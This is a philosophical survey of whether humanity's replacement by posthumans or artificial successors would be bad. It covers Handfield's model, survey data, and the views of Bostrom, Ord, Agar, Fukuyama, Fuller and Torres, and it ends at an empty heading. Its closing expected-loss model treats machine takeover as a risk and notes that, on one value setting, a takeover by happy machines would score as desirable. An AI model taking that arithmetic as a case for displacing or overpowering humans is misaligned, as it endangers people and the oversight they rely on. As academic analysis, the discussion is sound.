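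One of Panickssery's readers proposed a compromise in which people with ordinary human values would get everything within a billion light years, and those with impartial, transhumanist values would get the rest of the reachable universe. Another reader replied that ordinary people do not want to risk everything they care about to give the others a small chance at utopia. Still, if the universe is available, keeping Earth for humans takes only a tiny fraction of the resources. Shiller's complaint that human bodies take up too much room then mostly disappears, though it would still apply while everybody had to share one planet.

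### The people who come last

In *On Becoming Extinct*, the philosopher James Lenman doubts that it matters much, from an impersonal standpoint, when humanity ends. It will end eventually, and whenever it does, somebody will suffer the misfortunes involved. He suggests that our dismay at the thought of an early end resembles that of a couple who planned to have children and discover they cannot. People count on later generations to continue their work, and the last generation would have no one to do so.

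Lenman also denies that humanity can die young the way a person can. A person's childhood is a stage of development with its own needs, but the childhood of the species is just whatever came early. The present will count as humanity's childhood if humans last for countless millennia, and as its old age if they disappear tomorrow. This undermines the common argument that extinction now would be like the death of a promising child, but it does not affect the total view, which depends only on the number and quality of the lives that would be lost.

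Handfield builds on Lenman with a simple model. The well-being of generation *i*, when there are *n* generations in all, is

wᵢ(n) = pᵢ + sᵢ(n)

Here pᵢ stands for private goods, which a generation produces and enjoys by itself, and sᵢ(n) for shared goods, which it gets when later generations carry on its projects. A campaigner for just institutions, for example, achieves more if people still uphold them a century later.

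Suppose every generation has private goods worth 6, plus shared goods worth 3 if exactly one more generation follows, or 4 if at least two do. With three generations, their levels of well-being are 10, 9 and 6. Adding a fourth raises the second to 10 and the third to 9, and the fourth has 6. The fourth generation now has the misfortune of coming last, but nobody is worse off, because it would not otherwise have existed. Each generation therefore has a reason to want another one after it. Handfield calls such reasons partial. They are strongest for the people whose projects are at stake, although a kind observer would also want those projects to succeed.

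He adds that the later generations need not belong to our biological species, because cultural continuity is what matters. If unrelated aliens in a remote part of the universe produced the achievements we hope for from our descendants, this would not benefit us, because they would not be continuing anything of ours. He suggests that a fuller model could weight shared goods by how closely two generations are connected.

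That weighting makes the model useful for judging successors. If the third generation is the last human one and its artificial offspring take up human projects as fully as human children would, the last humans get their 3 points of shared goods and lose nothing by being last. If the connection is half as strong, they get 1.5. If the machines have no interest in anything humans cared about, the last humans get nothing, just as if a pandemic had left no successors, however happy the machines are. So the reason Handfield considers the most powerful one for prolonging the species is a reason to have heirs, who could be artificial.

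Handfield considers other reasons for wanting humanity to last and finds them weak. He compares a crowded population the size of New York's that dies out early with one the size of Swindon's that lasts much longer. Every life in one has an equally good counterpart in the other, and he sees no reason to prefer the longer history. He also finds it extremely difficult to believe that preserving the contents of the Uffizi Gallery for some years after the last human has died would be worth giving one person a hard kick in the shins. These examples are persuasive against the claims that duration is good in itself and that paintings matter when nobody can see them. They do not address Cohen's kind of attachment, so he treats it separately.

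Handfield's main conclusion is that partial and impartial reasons will eventually conflict. The Earth will become too hot to live on long before the Sun engulfs it in around five billion years. Even if people move to other stars, the universe will eventually run short of usable energy. At some point all future lives will be wretched, but the people alive then will still want successors to continue their projects. If the fourth generation's private goods were −20, creating it would add 4 points to the lives of earlier generations but be terrible for the newcomers. Handfield thinks it may take great moral courage to recognise when to stop creating new generations.

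He mentions the opposite conflict, in which the next generation would have wonderful lives but destroy everything that the present one values. People would then have partial reasons to prevent its existence and impartial reasons to allow it. He thinks this is improbable because cultural values rarely change so sharply from one generation to the next. He is probably right about humans, but machines could have entirely new values from the day they were switched on. A happy successor that cared nothing for human culture would create exactly this conflict. The last human generation would have reason to object, but on the total view their objection would be tiny compared with the happiness to come.

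Lenman and Handfield therefore agree with Scheffler that people have good reason to want a future in which others share their values. They add that the loss of such a future falls on particular people and is limited in size, so it is hard to use as a reason for keeping humanity going no matter what that requires.

### The charge of speciesism

People who say they prefer humans are usually told that this is a prejudice. The best-known example is Larry Page calling Elon Musk a "specieist" at Musk's 44th birthday party. According to the Business Insider report quoted in *Should The Future Be Human?*, the quarrel apparently ended their friendship.

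The charge of speciesism succeeds only if Musk prefers humans because of their species. Someone who prefers them because they are known to be conscious, while nobody is sure about digital beings, has a different reason, and would have to reconsider if the uncertainty disappeared. Species must also be a bad reason for the preference. Racism is wrong partly because skin colour has no bearing on what a person can suffer or hope for, and species would seem just as irrelevant if a conscious machine had the same capacities as a human.

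A racist mistreats people who exist, whereas Page was speaking about digital life that did not exist yet, and declining to create a being does not mistreat it. A couple who stop at two children, for example, are not discriminating against a third. Page's accusation would have much more force if conscious machines already existed and Musk wanted to destroy or enslave them. As an argument that people must create digital beings and leave them the world, it needs the extra premise that failing to benefit merely possible beings can be discrimination. Someone who accepts the total view may think that not creating happy beings is a great loss, but that loss is different from an injustice to them.

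Savulescu's reply to Williams, subtitled *What Do We Owe the Gods?* (2009), avoids this difficulty by supposing that enhanced beings already exist. He holds that moral status depends on capacities, not species, so a preference for humans as such really is a prejudice. On this view, it would be absurd for an enhanced person who could no longer have children with ordinary humans to lose her moral claims because her chromosomes had changed. This is a strong argument about how to treat posthumans, but it does not show that unenhanced people must make way for them, since equal status would give neither group a duty to disappear.

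Savulescu and Shiller, who both regard attachment to our species as a bias, can point out that people have often used loyalty to excuse cruelty. Williams's defenders can answer that the fault lay in the cruelty, and that most people do not become wicked by caring more about their own children than about a neighbour's.

The dispute is easier to judge if we distinguish giving humans extra weight from giving other beings none. If human interests count double, saving one human from an injury takes priority over saving one conscious machine from an equal injury, but not over saving three. If the interests of machines count for nothing, sparing one person a headache would justify torturing a million machines. Giving machines no weight is indefensible if they can suffer. Extra weight for humans is at least a recognisable form of partiality, and Musk commits himself to nothing more by calling himself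 pro-human.

Giving human well-being extra weight protects humans less than supporters of the idea may hope. In the earlier example about resources, the artificial beings had ten times the total well-being of the enhanced humans, so human well-being would have to count more than ten times as much for the comparison to favor the humans. If the machines were a thousand times as efficient, the weight would have to be correspondingly larger. Someone who wants humans to continue no matter how much well-being would be lost needs a different argument. One option is a prerogative, a permission not to sacrifice oneself and one's own for the greater good. Most people accept something like this in ordinary life. A man with two healthy kidneys may keep both, even though a stranger would gain more from one than he would lose.

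### What people say when asked

Much of this argument relies on claims about what people value, which psychologists can investigate. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78 per cent said yes. Those who expected a better future tended to judge extinction worse (a correlation of 0.51). Asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, participants averaged 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint, so they were far from convinced of the total view.

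The main experiments adapted Parfit's comparison. Participants considered a world with no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked the three in that order, from best to worst, then said which difference was greater. Anyone who chose the difference between the second and third counted as finding extinction *uniquely bad*.

The researchers varied the description. In one version, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. In a third, the researchers reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, and in a fourth they told participants that, if humanity survived, it would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression. The table gives the share of participants with the expected ranking who found extinction uniquely bad.

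| Version | British public (1,251 people) | American public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People devoted to reducing existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

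Parfit predicted that most people would disagree with him, and most participants did when given the plain description. Schubert and colleagues think participants focused on the immediate deaths, which are nearly as numerous in the smaller catastrophe. The results for the zebra and sterilisation versions fit this explanation, because both versions make the immediate harm to people less vivid, although the effect of sterilisation among Americans fell just short of statistical significance.

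The promise of a very good future had the largest effect, which seems to show that many people care about losing future happiness once they believe it would come. But this version also told participants that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which the long-term reminder did not mention. Some of the difference between 50 and 77 per cent may therefore reflect a wish for human culture to last, which is Scheffler's reason for wanting humanity to continue rather than the total view's.

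The percentages also exclude participants who did not give the expected ranking. Among the Oxford students who read the plain description, 65 of 99 gave that ranking, so the 37 per cent amounts to 24 people. The group devoted to reducing existential risk was small and had chosen the cause beforehand, so its agreement with Parfit is unsurprising. In the British and American samples, people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This is mild evidence that the judgement is not just careless, but it is not evidence that the judgement is correct, because clever people still disagree about population ethics after decades of reflection.

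More recent surveys suggest that most people think extinction would be bad. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked Americans in 2022 and 2024 and Chinese participants in 2023 about extinction within roughly the next century. In each sample, 66 to 70 per cent called it bad, 21 to 27 per cent neither good nor bad, and 7 to 9 per cent good. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly for thinking it bad were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. Successors who inherited human knowledge could prevent the loss of progress, and in generational replacement nobody dies in pain. The duty to future generations is harder to interpret, because participants may have meant a duty to ensure that those generations exist or a duty to treat them well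 if they do.

The 2024 survey defined extinction as a state in which "no human being will ever live anymore". Read literally, this includes generational replacement, but most participants imagined a catastrophe that killed everyone and caused great suffering. On average they still considered extinction bad without the suffering, so equivalence views do not fully describe their opinions. This finding does not show what they would think of being succeeded by happy machines.

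People's priorities were also less sensitive to argument than a philosopher might expect. Americans ranked preventing extinction below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above transport and car crashes. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues first asked half of them how probable the death of a whole city would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority. When then asked the same question about human extinction, this half gave a median of 9.5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in the other half, but there was no measurable difference in how the two groups divided resources between extinction and other problems. If people's stated reasons do not drive their choices, a survey of those reasons may not reliably predict what they would choose.

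Neither team asked about successors. An experiment could keep the very good future from Schubert's study and change only who enjoys it. The last human would die of old age, and artificial beings would inherit the culture and live happily. If most people still found the end of humanity uniquely bad, lost happiness and lost culture could not explain why. That result would support Panickssery's claim that her preference is widely shared, and it would matter to any government that wanted public consent for creating successors. It would not refute Page or Savulescu, because a widely shared preference can still be a prejudice.

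Even specialists can be hard to survey on this subject. Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* invited philosophy students and professors to answer about fifty questions that Torres had helped to prepare, including what they would think if a new species of humans replaced us. One reader noticed that a statement about whether a world without humanity would "be good" could mean either that such a world would be good in itself or that it would be better than a world with humans. Someone who expects happy machines to replace us could agree with the first claim and reject the second.

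## How writers on enhancement and on existential risk judge the same transitions

Published arguments are easier to interpret than survey answers, and several writers have said enough about both posthumans and extinction to show how they would judge the six cases. Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and introduced the term "existential risk", so writers do not divide neatly into people who write about enhancement and welcome the end of *Homo sapiens* and people who write about existential risk and dread it.

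### Catastrophes in which nobody has to die

All four of Bostrom's classes of existential disaster involve losing a good posthuman future. Bangs and crunches usually prevent posthumans from ever existing, while in shrieks and whimpers posthumans do come to exist but little of value results.

Bostrom describes several routes to a crunch, in which humans survive but never become posthuman. If civilisation collapsed after using up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals, the survivors might never recover. A fundamentalist religious or ecological movement might win control of the world and make its rule permanent through surveillance or mind control. He also includes "technological arrest", in which becoming posthuman proves too difficult.

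Bostrom counts the permanent standstill as a disaster, however comfortable it is, because it is a crunch. Technological arrest is the hardest case to call a crunch, because the people in it could be free, prosperous and trying as hard as they can to advance. If posthumanity turned out to be physically impossible, it would be odd to say that they had lost the potential for it, so the label makes sense only if somebody could have overcome the obstacle. Bostrom thought crunches much less probable than bangs and advised readers not to let them dominate their thinking.

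Bostrom was just as willing to call a posthuman future a disaster. In one of his shrieks, an uploaded mind makes itself far more intelligent than anyone else and then stops others from uploading. The resulting world reflects the preferences of one selfish mind, and might be worse than nothing. Bostrom lists a badly programmed superintelligence among both the shrieks and the bangs, which helps to explain why the takeover by flourishing machines is so hard to classify. If the machines count as a form of posthumanity, the takeover is at worst a shriek, and it is not even a shriek if their civilisation contains much of what is possible and desirable.

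A whimper happens more slowly. One example is the erosion of values that Bostrom later described in his paper on evolution, where uploads outsource their own thinking. Another is a race to colonise space, in which selection favours whoever puts everything into sending out more probes, until the race has used up the resources that could have supported good lives. Though a transhumanist, he suspects that nobody could stop such a process once it had begun, and that the only feasible protection may be to prevent it from starting. This advice also applies to gradual enhancement if competition decides which upgrades people buy.

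The definition of a shriek depends on what is desirable, and Bostrom notes that this could depend on who is alive now. Many people want to become posthuman themselves. If a desirable future must include as many of them as possible, then even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be a major existential disaster, because nearly everyone alive today would have died first. By this standard, gradual enhancement over two centuries would be a catastrophe even if it went perfectly, unless the early upgrades kept most of today's people alive to see the later ones. Bostrom says the question raises a profound problem about value, which he does not try to solve.

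### Ord on changing humanity and on leaving it alone

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) groups existential catastrophes by the kind of future that people get locked into: extinction, unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or unrecoverable dystopia, where civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. A peaceful standstill, such as a million more years of life as we know it, does not fit easily into any of these. It would have to count as a dystopia, which is a strong word for it. It fits better under Ord's general definition of existential catastrophe, as a loss of potential.

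The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* quotes Ord as saying that reaching humanity's potential "would likely involve us being transformed into something beyond the humanity of today". He says he loves humanity for its capacity to flourish, not because we are *Homo sapiens*. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure*, he describes present-day humanity as a seed to protect so it can grow into something more. But he warns in *The Precipice* that transforming ourselves could bring injustice, split humanity into groups, or trade away something precious through short-sightedness or fierce competition. He describes his attitude as cautious optimism.

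He proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then take a great deal of time to decide what to do with the future, a period he calls the Long Reflection. Haydn Belfield, in *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* (2021), says that its supporters would put off transhumanist enhancement and large-scale space settlement until it was complete. Belfield writes that if people then decided never to become posthuman or leave Earth, longtermists, who hold that improving the very long-run future is a leading moral priority, would not necessarily say that those people had destroyed their potential, and might say that this was one way of using it.

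Belfield's reading is hard to reconcile with Ord's remark that staying as we are forever might give up most of what we could have been, unless the decision stays open. People who choose in every century not to become posthuman still have the option in the next, and their history would look like a permanent standstill only in retrospect. But if they bind all their descendants to the choice, it is wrong on the total view, no matter how long they thought about it. To accept a permanent refusal, a longtermist therefore has to value something besides total well-being, such as humanity's right to decide for itself, and some longtermists do. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* denies that transhumanism, space expansion or total utilitarianism is an inherent part of longtermism, but allows that some longtermists have good reasons to support them.

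### Human nature, repugnance and a treaty

Critics of enhancement see the standstill differently. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that equal rights depend on a nature that all humans share. By human nature he means the behaviour and characteristics typical of the species that come from genes rather than upbringing. He calls the part that deserves respect "Factor X", and holds that it consists of reason, language, emotion and other abilities together and cannot be reduced to any one of them. He fears that if biotechnology gave some people a different nature, there would no longer be a common basis for treating everyone as equals. He also thinks that good traits are linked to bad ones, so that someone who could not feel jealousy might be unable to feel love.

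In 2004, Fukuyama called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea. In the chapter *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?*, the philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner identifies the desirability of becoming posthuman as one of the movement's key premises. Fukuyama rejects that premise, but his fear is political and applies most directly to a partly enhanced world. In gradual enhancement, everyone chooses upgrades, so if they all changed at about the same pace, there might be no unequal groups. Fukuyama would then have to rely on the claim that nobody can remove the worse parts of human nature without damaging the better ones.

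The bioethicist Leon Kass gives more weight to feeling. He holds that repugnance is sometimes "the emotional expression of deep wisdom" that reason cannot fully put into words, and that widespread revulsion at cloning shows that the practice violates something people rightly value. The American Scholar objects that racial mixing and homosexuality once disgusted most people too. Test-tube babies seemed sinister to many in 1978, but about eight million people have since been born through in vitro fertilisation. Repugnance may be a reason to look for a moral problem, but these examples show that it cannot prove there is one.

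Kass has a better argument about limits. He thinks that a dignified life includes engagement, seriousness, the practice of virtue and the aspiration to something higher, and that people would lose these if technology removed the limits they struggle against. This is persuasive about a pill that produces contentment without achievement, but less so about greater abilities, because a composer with twice Mozart's talent could attempt music that was twice as hard to write. In the same magazine's interpretation, Kass worries that there would be no glory in being Mozart if everyone were far better than Mozart. But glory comes from standing out, and people could still stand out among equally enhanced rivals.

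George Annas, a health lawyer, is concerned with survival. In a 2002 article, he, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi proposed an international treaty to ban reproductive cloning and heritable genetic changes. They predict that posthumans might see ordinary humans as inferior and fit for slavery or slaughter, and that humans might foresee this and strike first. Because of this potential for genocide, they describe species-altering experiments as potential weapons of mass destruction. They also argue that no scientist or company may decide for everyone else to conduct such experiments, and that only a body representing the whole world could authorise them.

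Annas therefore opposes enhancement for a reason that a researcher on existential risk could share. However, his treaty would cover only some routes to replacement. It would prohibit heritable genetic enhancement but permit artificial offspring, even though a powerful population of machines could threaten humans in much the same way.

### Bostrom on posthuman dignity

Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* answers two worries, that becoming posthuman would be degrading and that posthumans would be dangerous. He distinguishes dignity as the moral status that entitles every person to basic respect from dignity as a kind of excellence or nobility, which people have to different degrees. He sees no reason why posthumans should lack the first, and thinks they might have more of the second than we do.

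He answers the claim that human nature is a gift we should not tamper with by noting that nature also gave us cancer, malaria and dementia, and that our own nature includes a susceptibility to commit murder and genocide. People have to decide which parts to keep, and they can't do that simply by asking which are natural. He adds that a hunter-gatherer might already see us as posthuman, and that we do not usually think we lost our dignity by becoming so.

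Kass often cites *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a drugged and contented society, as a picture of where biotechnology could lead. Bostrom answers that the novel is not about enhancement, since its rulers use technology to stunt people's minds and feelings. His 2002 paper lists the book as a well-known example of a crunch. Both men dislike the society Huxley imagined, which Kass attributes to people giving up their limits and Bostrom to a government imposing new ones.

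Bostrom has also replied directly to Fukuyama. He says Fukuyama's argument depends on three assumptions: that humans have a unique essence, that only beings with this essence can have equal rights, and that enhancement would remove it. The second is the hardest to defend, because someone born without some typical human emotion would still have the right to a fair trial.

As for the danger, Bostrom argues that there would probably be a continuous range of differently enhanced people, overlapping with the unenhanced, rather than two separate populations. Laws already protect weaker citizens from stronger ones, and he expects they could continue to do so. This is reasonable if enhancement spreads slowly and widely, but it is a poor reply to the possibility that one person suddenly leaps ahead. Bostrom himself describes such a leap, in which an upload prevents anyone else from uploading, and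 he and Annas have similar fears about that scenario.

Equal status may not be secure either. In a 2013 paper, the philosopher Nicholas Agar argued that enhancement might produce beings with a higher moral status than persons, whose needs could justify sacrificing ordinary people. Anyone who bases moral status on capacities, as Savulescu does, has to explain why status should stop rising once a being is capable enough to be a person. One possible explanation is that everyone above a threshold has equal rights, much as every adult has one vote.

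### Agar's case for moderate enhancement

Agar is more favourable to technology than Kass. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he accepts moderate enhancement, which improves people within or close to the present human range, and rejects radical enhancement, which takes important abilities far beyond it. His central idea is species-relativism, the view that members of one species may rightly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another.

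To a mind that ran a thousand times faster than a human one, an hour of family conversation over dinner would seem to last about six weeks, most of it spent waiting for the next word. A human parent who became such a mind might find the dinner unbearable and be delighted with whatever replaced it. This example is not Agar's. Species-relativism implies that humans have good reason to stay in a form in which the things they value keep their value, even if posthumans would have equally good reason not to come back. It does not imply that the new life would be bad.

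Agar compares radical enhancement to *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, a film in which alien pods replace people with contented duplicates. The duplicates' contentment gives the remaining humans no reason to stop resisting, and he thinks that the contentment of posthumans would likewise give us no reason to become like them. Bostrom could reply with his comparison to growing up. Children lose interest in their favourite games, but few people think this is a reason to remain a child. Agar can answer that adulthood is part of a human life, and that a mother can still see why her son loves the swings. But slow enhancement might preserve that understanding, so Agar's argument is strongest against sudden change.

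Agar measures enhancement against present human abilities, so a long series of moderate steps can add up to radical enhancement. This standard prevents the mistake of the woman who changed by 1 per cent a year and never judged the total. But people several generations from now, who have already changed somewhat, may not see why our abilities should set the limit for them.

Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, finds only one morally compelling reason to become posthuman, that it would be better than being human, and questions whether that reason succeeds. Agar would ask whose standard of "better" applies. This is a strong objection to the claim that people would benefit from becoming posthuman, but it is weaker against Shiller, who does not claim that anybody would be transformed. In generational replacement the parents stay human, so Agar needs another reason why they should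 not create beings with values of their own. He could say that parents want children whose lives they can share.

Agar has a separate argument against uploading, which he calls Searle's Wager after the philosopher John Searle, who denied that running a program is enough to produce a mind. If Searle is right, anyone who uploads destructively dies and leaves behind a machine that feels nothing. If he is wrong, the upload gains extra abilities. Agar expects that by the time uploading is possible, medicine will also offer much longer and healthier biological lives, so people who refuse to upload will give up little.

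Suppose, for illustration, that a biological life with advanced medicine is worth 80, a conscious upload 100 and a failed upload 0. Uploading is then a good bet only if it has more than an 80 per cent chance of working. If the person is dying and biological life offers only 10, a chance above 10 per cent is enough. The wager is therefore a good reason for healthy people to wait, but it is weaker for dying people and has no force for someone who would lose nothing by trying, such as a person whose brain could be scanned after death.

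### How transhumanists came to write about risk

In *Effective Altruism*, Gleiberman (2023) gives a hostile account of how the two subjects became connected. In the 1980s and 1990s, the best-known transhumanists were Max More's Extropians, libertarians who wanted technology to advance as fast as possible and often distrusted government. By the late 1990s, Bostrom, the sociologist James Hughes and others were founding more respectable organisations. In a 2002 strategy document, Hughes advised transhumanists to drop their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make new technologies safe and fairly distributed.

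According to Gleiberman, they then appealed for support in two ways. One was to present the technologies as ways to save lives. The longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey, for example, argued that curing ageing would save more people than anything else, since over 100,000 die every day of causes that hardly ever kill the young. The other was to emphasise existential risk, which she says worked better because it sounded cautious. In her account, Eliezer Yudkowsky's attempt to bring about a friendly superintelligence, for instance, became a field called AI safety. She calls the tactic inoculation, meaning that people admit a project's dangers in advance to protect it from attack. She considers effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, a "Trojan horse" for the same programme.

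She has good evidence that the people and the goals stayed much the same, but it does not show that their concern about risk was a tactic. The first version of Bostrom's paper on existential risk dates from 2001, before Hughes gave his advice. Bostrom was also open about the goal, since his definition of a crunch makes it a disaster if people never become posthuman. Even if some transhumanists adopted the subject because it was respectable, their motives would not make an engineered pandemic any less dangerous.

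Gleiberman is more convincing when she points to a tension in how Bostrom talks about superintelligence. He has said that it will happen unless some cataclysm destroys us first, so the only question is how to make it go well. He has also said that it would be a huge tragedy if nobody ever developed it. There is little point in worrying about that if superintelligence is practically inevitable. But his own list of crunches assumes that a world government could prevent it, in which case people can choose whether to build it, and those who want it have to defend that choice.

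### Fuller's objection from the other side

The sociologist Steve Fuller thinks the turn to risk has gone too far. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he calls Bostrom's idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because it treats risk as a threat rather than an opportunity. Fuller describes this outlook as *precautionary*, since its main goal is to avoid the worst outcome. He prefers a *proactionary* outlook, which focuses on what people could gain from radical change.

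Fuller takes as his model Herman Kahn, an American strategist who planned for nuclear war during the Cold War. He credits this kind of thinking with social innovations that ordinary politics would have obstructed, and he traces the origin of the internet to the American military's wish to keep scientists in contact after an attack. He also thinks a disaster is much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it, leaving survivors to rebuild society in a better form.

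These examples support planning for disasters more than they support accepting them. As Fuller himself says in his IEET essay, none of the worst cases of the Cold War happened, so the benefits came from preparing for a war that nobody had to fight. The examples also concern disasters that leave survivors. Bostrom had already explained that trial and error does not work for existential risks, because there is no opportunity to learn from the error.

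Fuller also complains that Bostrom separates humans too sharply from machines and refuses to consider that being human might not require the body of *Homo sapiens*. This is unfair, because Bostrom does not define humanity as a species, and his 2002 paper describes a successful upload as preserving a person's memories, values and consciousness. He and Fuller agree that people could leave the human body behind, but disagree about how much danger is acceptable in making that transition.

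Part of Fuller's essay concerns what psychologists call adaptive preference formation, in which people come to want whatever they expect to get. He suggests that coming through a technological upheaval successfully depends largely on whether people, perhaps in the next generation, change their values enough to see it as positive. He concedes that those who did not survive, or who formed their values earlier, might disagree. This concession matters because almost any takeover, including one by Agar's body snatchers, would pass the test if the victors were the only judges.

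### Is aiming at posthumanity a form of pro-extinctionism?

Torres's accusation is nearly the opposite of Fuller's. Torres takes extinction to mean the end of *Homo sapiens* and doubts that ordinary humans would survive in a world run by posthumans. Torres therefore regards aiming at such a world as a form of pro-extinctionism, alongside the views of pessimists and radical environmentalists.

The label fits Shiller, who uses the word "extinction" himself. It fits other transhumanists less well, because someone can want posthumans to exist without wanting humans to disappear. Anders Sandberg, quoted in The American Scholar, defends a right to modify one's own body, based on the same autonomy that entitles disabled people to refuse corrective surgery. That principle protects people who want to stay as they are. Torres can answer that competition might leave them little real freedom to do so.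 Sutton's condition that change be voluntary has the same problem. The charge therefore depends on a forecast of what would happen to people who refused to change, and on whether transhumanists would act to protect them.

Transhumanists can also reply that voluntary change does not amount to dying out. The Kurzweil Library's *The Last Human* calls the result of progressive self-transformation a "pseudoextinction", because it would not end our lineage. Humans would produce their own successors by speeding up their evolution, whereas the sabre-toothed tiger left no descendants.

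That reply combines a point about consent with a point about continuity. Consent answers the complaint that somebody has been wronged, but people could also consent to a real extinction. Bostrom imagines everyone agreeing to commit suicide or to stop having children. He says this would not be a disaster if existence really were worse than non-existence, but would be an existential disaster if they were mistaken, so their agreement does not settle the matter for him. Gradual enhancement differs from dying out because the people themselves, or their children, are still there afterwards. In generational replacement only the artificial offspring remain, so Torres's label fits better there, even though everybody agreed.

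### Six writers on the six cases

In the table, "stated" means that the writer has judged the case or one very like it, and "inferred" means that the verdict follows from the writer's more general views.

| Case | Bostrom | Ord | Agar | Fukuyama | Fuller | Torres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual enhancement | Good if it keeps what people value (stated) | Good if people are careful (stated) | Bad once it becomes radical (stated) | Bad (stated) | Good (inferred) | Ends the species; how bad depends on how it happens (inferred) |
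| Generational replacement | Depends on the offspring (inferred) | Depends on the offspring (inferred) | Bad (inferred) | Bad (inferred) | Acceptable if the offspring carry on human thought (inferred) | Pro-extinctionist to aim at it (stated) |
| Takeover by flourishing machines | Terrible for the victims, but existential only if the machines' future is undesirable (inferred) | Terrible for the victims, but existential only if the machines are not moral agents with a good future (inferred) | Bad (inferred) | Bad (inferred) | Unclear | Catastrophe (stated) |
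| Takeover by unconscious machines | Catastrophe (inferred) | Catastrophe (inferred) | Bad (inferred) | Bad (inferred) | Probably bad (inferred) | Catastrophe (inferred) |
| Permanent standstill | Catastrophe (stated) | Probably a great loss (stated), but perhaps not if people keep choosing it (inferred) | Acceptable (inferred) | Acceptable under a free government (inferred) | Bad (inferred) | Acceptable (inferred) |
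| Extinction without successors | Catastrophe (stated) | Catastrophe (stated) | Bad (inferred) | Bad (inferred) | Bad (inferred) | Bad, at least for those who die (stated) |

Both sides of this disagreement include students of enhancement and students of existential risk. Bostrom and Ord, who study existential risk, agree with Fuller on the standstill, though Fuller thinks Bostrom much too timid. Torres also studies existential risk but is closer to Agar and Fukuyama. The writers disagree here about whether the most valuable things about humanity could exist in beings of another kind, and whether it would be a great loss if such beings never existed.

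Annas wants a treaty to prevent the creation of posthumans and Bostrom hopes to become one, but both think a mistake in creating them could be fatal to everyone else. Fuller, by contrast, would accept a good deal of danger for the sake of the change.

Fukuyama, Agar and Ord could all support a fifty-year ban on radical enhancement and superintelligence, but for different reasons. Fukuyama and Agar could support it because it keeps people human, and Ord because it allows time to think. Fuller would probably oppose it. Bostrom would have reasons for and against it, since it might prevent a disaster but many people now alive would die before it expired. If a government then proposed to make the ban permanent, Ord would have a strong reason to object, and Bostrom would have to call the permanent ban a crunch.

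## What the answer does to the priority of preventing extinction

A government that could reduce only one danger would want to know which one threatened the greatest loss. People who agree about how likely each disaster is can still disagree about which loss would be greatest, because they place different values on what would come afterwards. A small model can illustrate how much this disagreement affects the choice.

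### Three risks and two unknown values

Let a good long future have a value of 1 and extinction without successors a value of 0. Let *s* be the value of the future that machines would build after killing everyone, and *c* the value of a permanent standstill. To use invented probabilities, suppose that this century there is a 2 per cent chance of a pandemic that kills everyone, a 10 per cent chance of a machine takeover and a 5 per cent chance of a standstill. At most one of these happens, and the good future follows if none does.

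The expected loss from each risk is its probability multiplied by the value it would destroy:

- pandemic: 0.02
- takeover: 0.10 × (1 − *s*)
- standstill: 0.05 × (1 − *c*)

| Value of the machines' future (*s*) | Expected loss from takeover | Compared with the pandemic's 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | Five times as large |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | Two and a half times as large |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | Equal |
| 0.95 | 0.005 | A quarter as large |

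If the machines feel nothing, *s* is 0 on the total view and takeover is by far the worst of the three. Once *s* passes 0.8, the pandemic is a greater danger than takeover. That threshold depends on the invented probabilities, since it equals 1 minus the ratio of the pandemic's probability to the takeover's. If takeover were only 4 per cent likely, the threshold would fall to 0.5.

*s* can be below 0 or above 1. If the machines spent their existence suffering, *s* might be −1, and the expected loss would double to 0.20. If they were conscious, happy and inventive enough to make their future better than a human one, *s* might be 1.2. The expected loss would then be −0.02, so by this calculation a takeover would be desirable.

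The loss from the standstill can vary just as much. On the total view, which counts every life that a standstill would prevent, *c* is near 0 and the loss is near 0.05. That is more than the loss from the pandemic and, once *s* passes 0.5, more than the loss from the takeover too. Someone who gives no weight to lives that never begin, and is content for people to stay as they are, would put *c* near 1 and hardly consider the standstill a risk.

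Someone who accepts all three probabilities and sets *s* at 0.9 and *c* at 0 ranks the standstill worst (0.05), then the pandemic (0.02), then the takeover (0.01). Someone who accepts the same probabilities but sets *s* at 0 and *c* at 1 ranks them in the reverse order.

A risk with a larger expected loss does not always deserve more money, because some risks are easier to reduce. Suppose a grant could lower the pandemic risk by 0.1 percentage points or the takeover risk by 0.3 points. Reducing the takeover risk is the better use of the grant if *s* is below two-thirds. Some measures also help against both risks. Laboratories that refuse to synthesise dangerous viruses for strangers hinder both terrorists and hostile machines, and supporting them does not require an opinion about *s*.

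### Counting the dead

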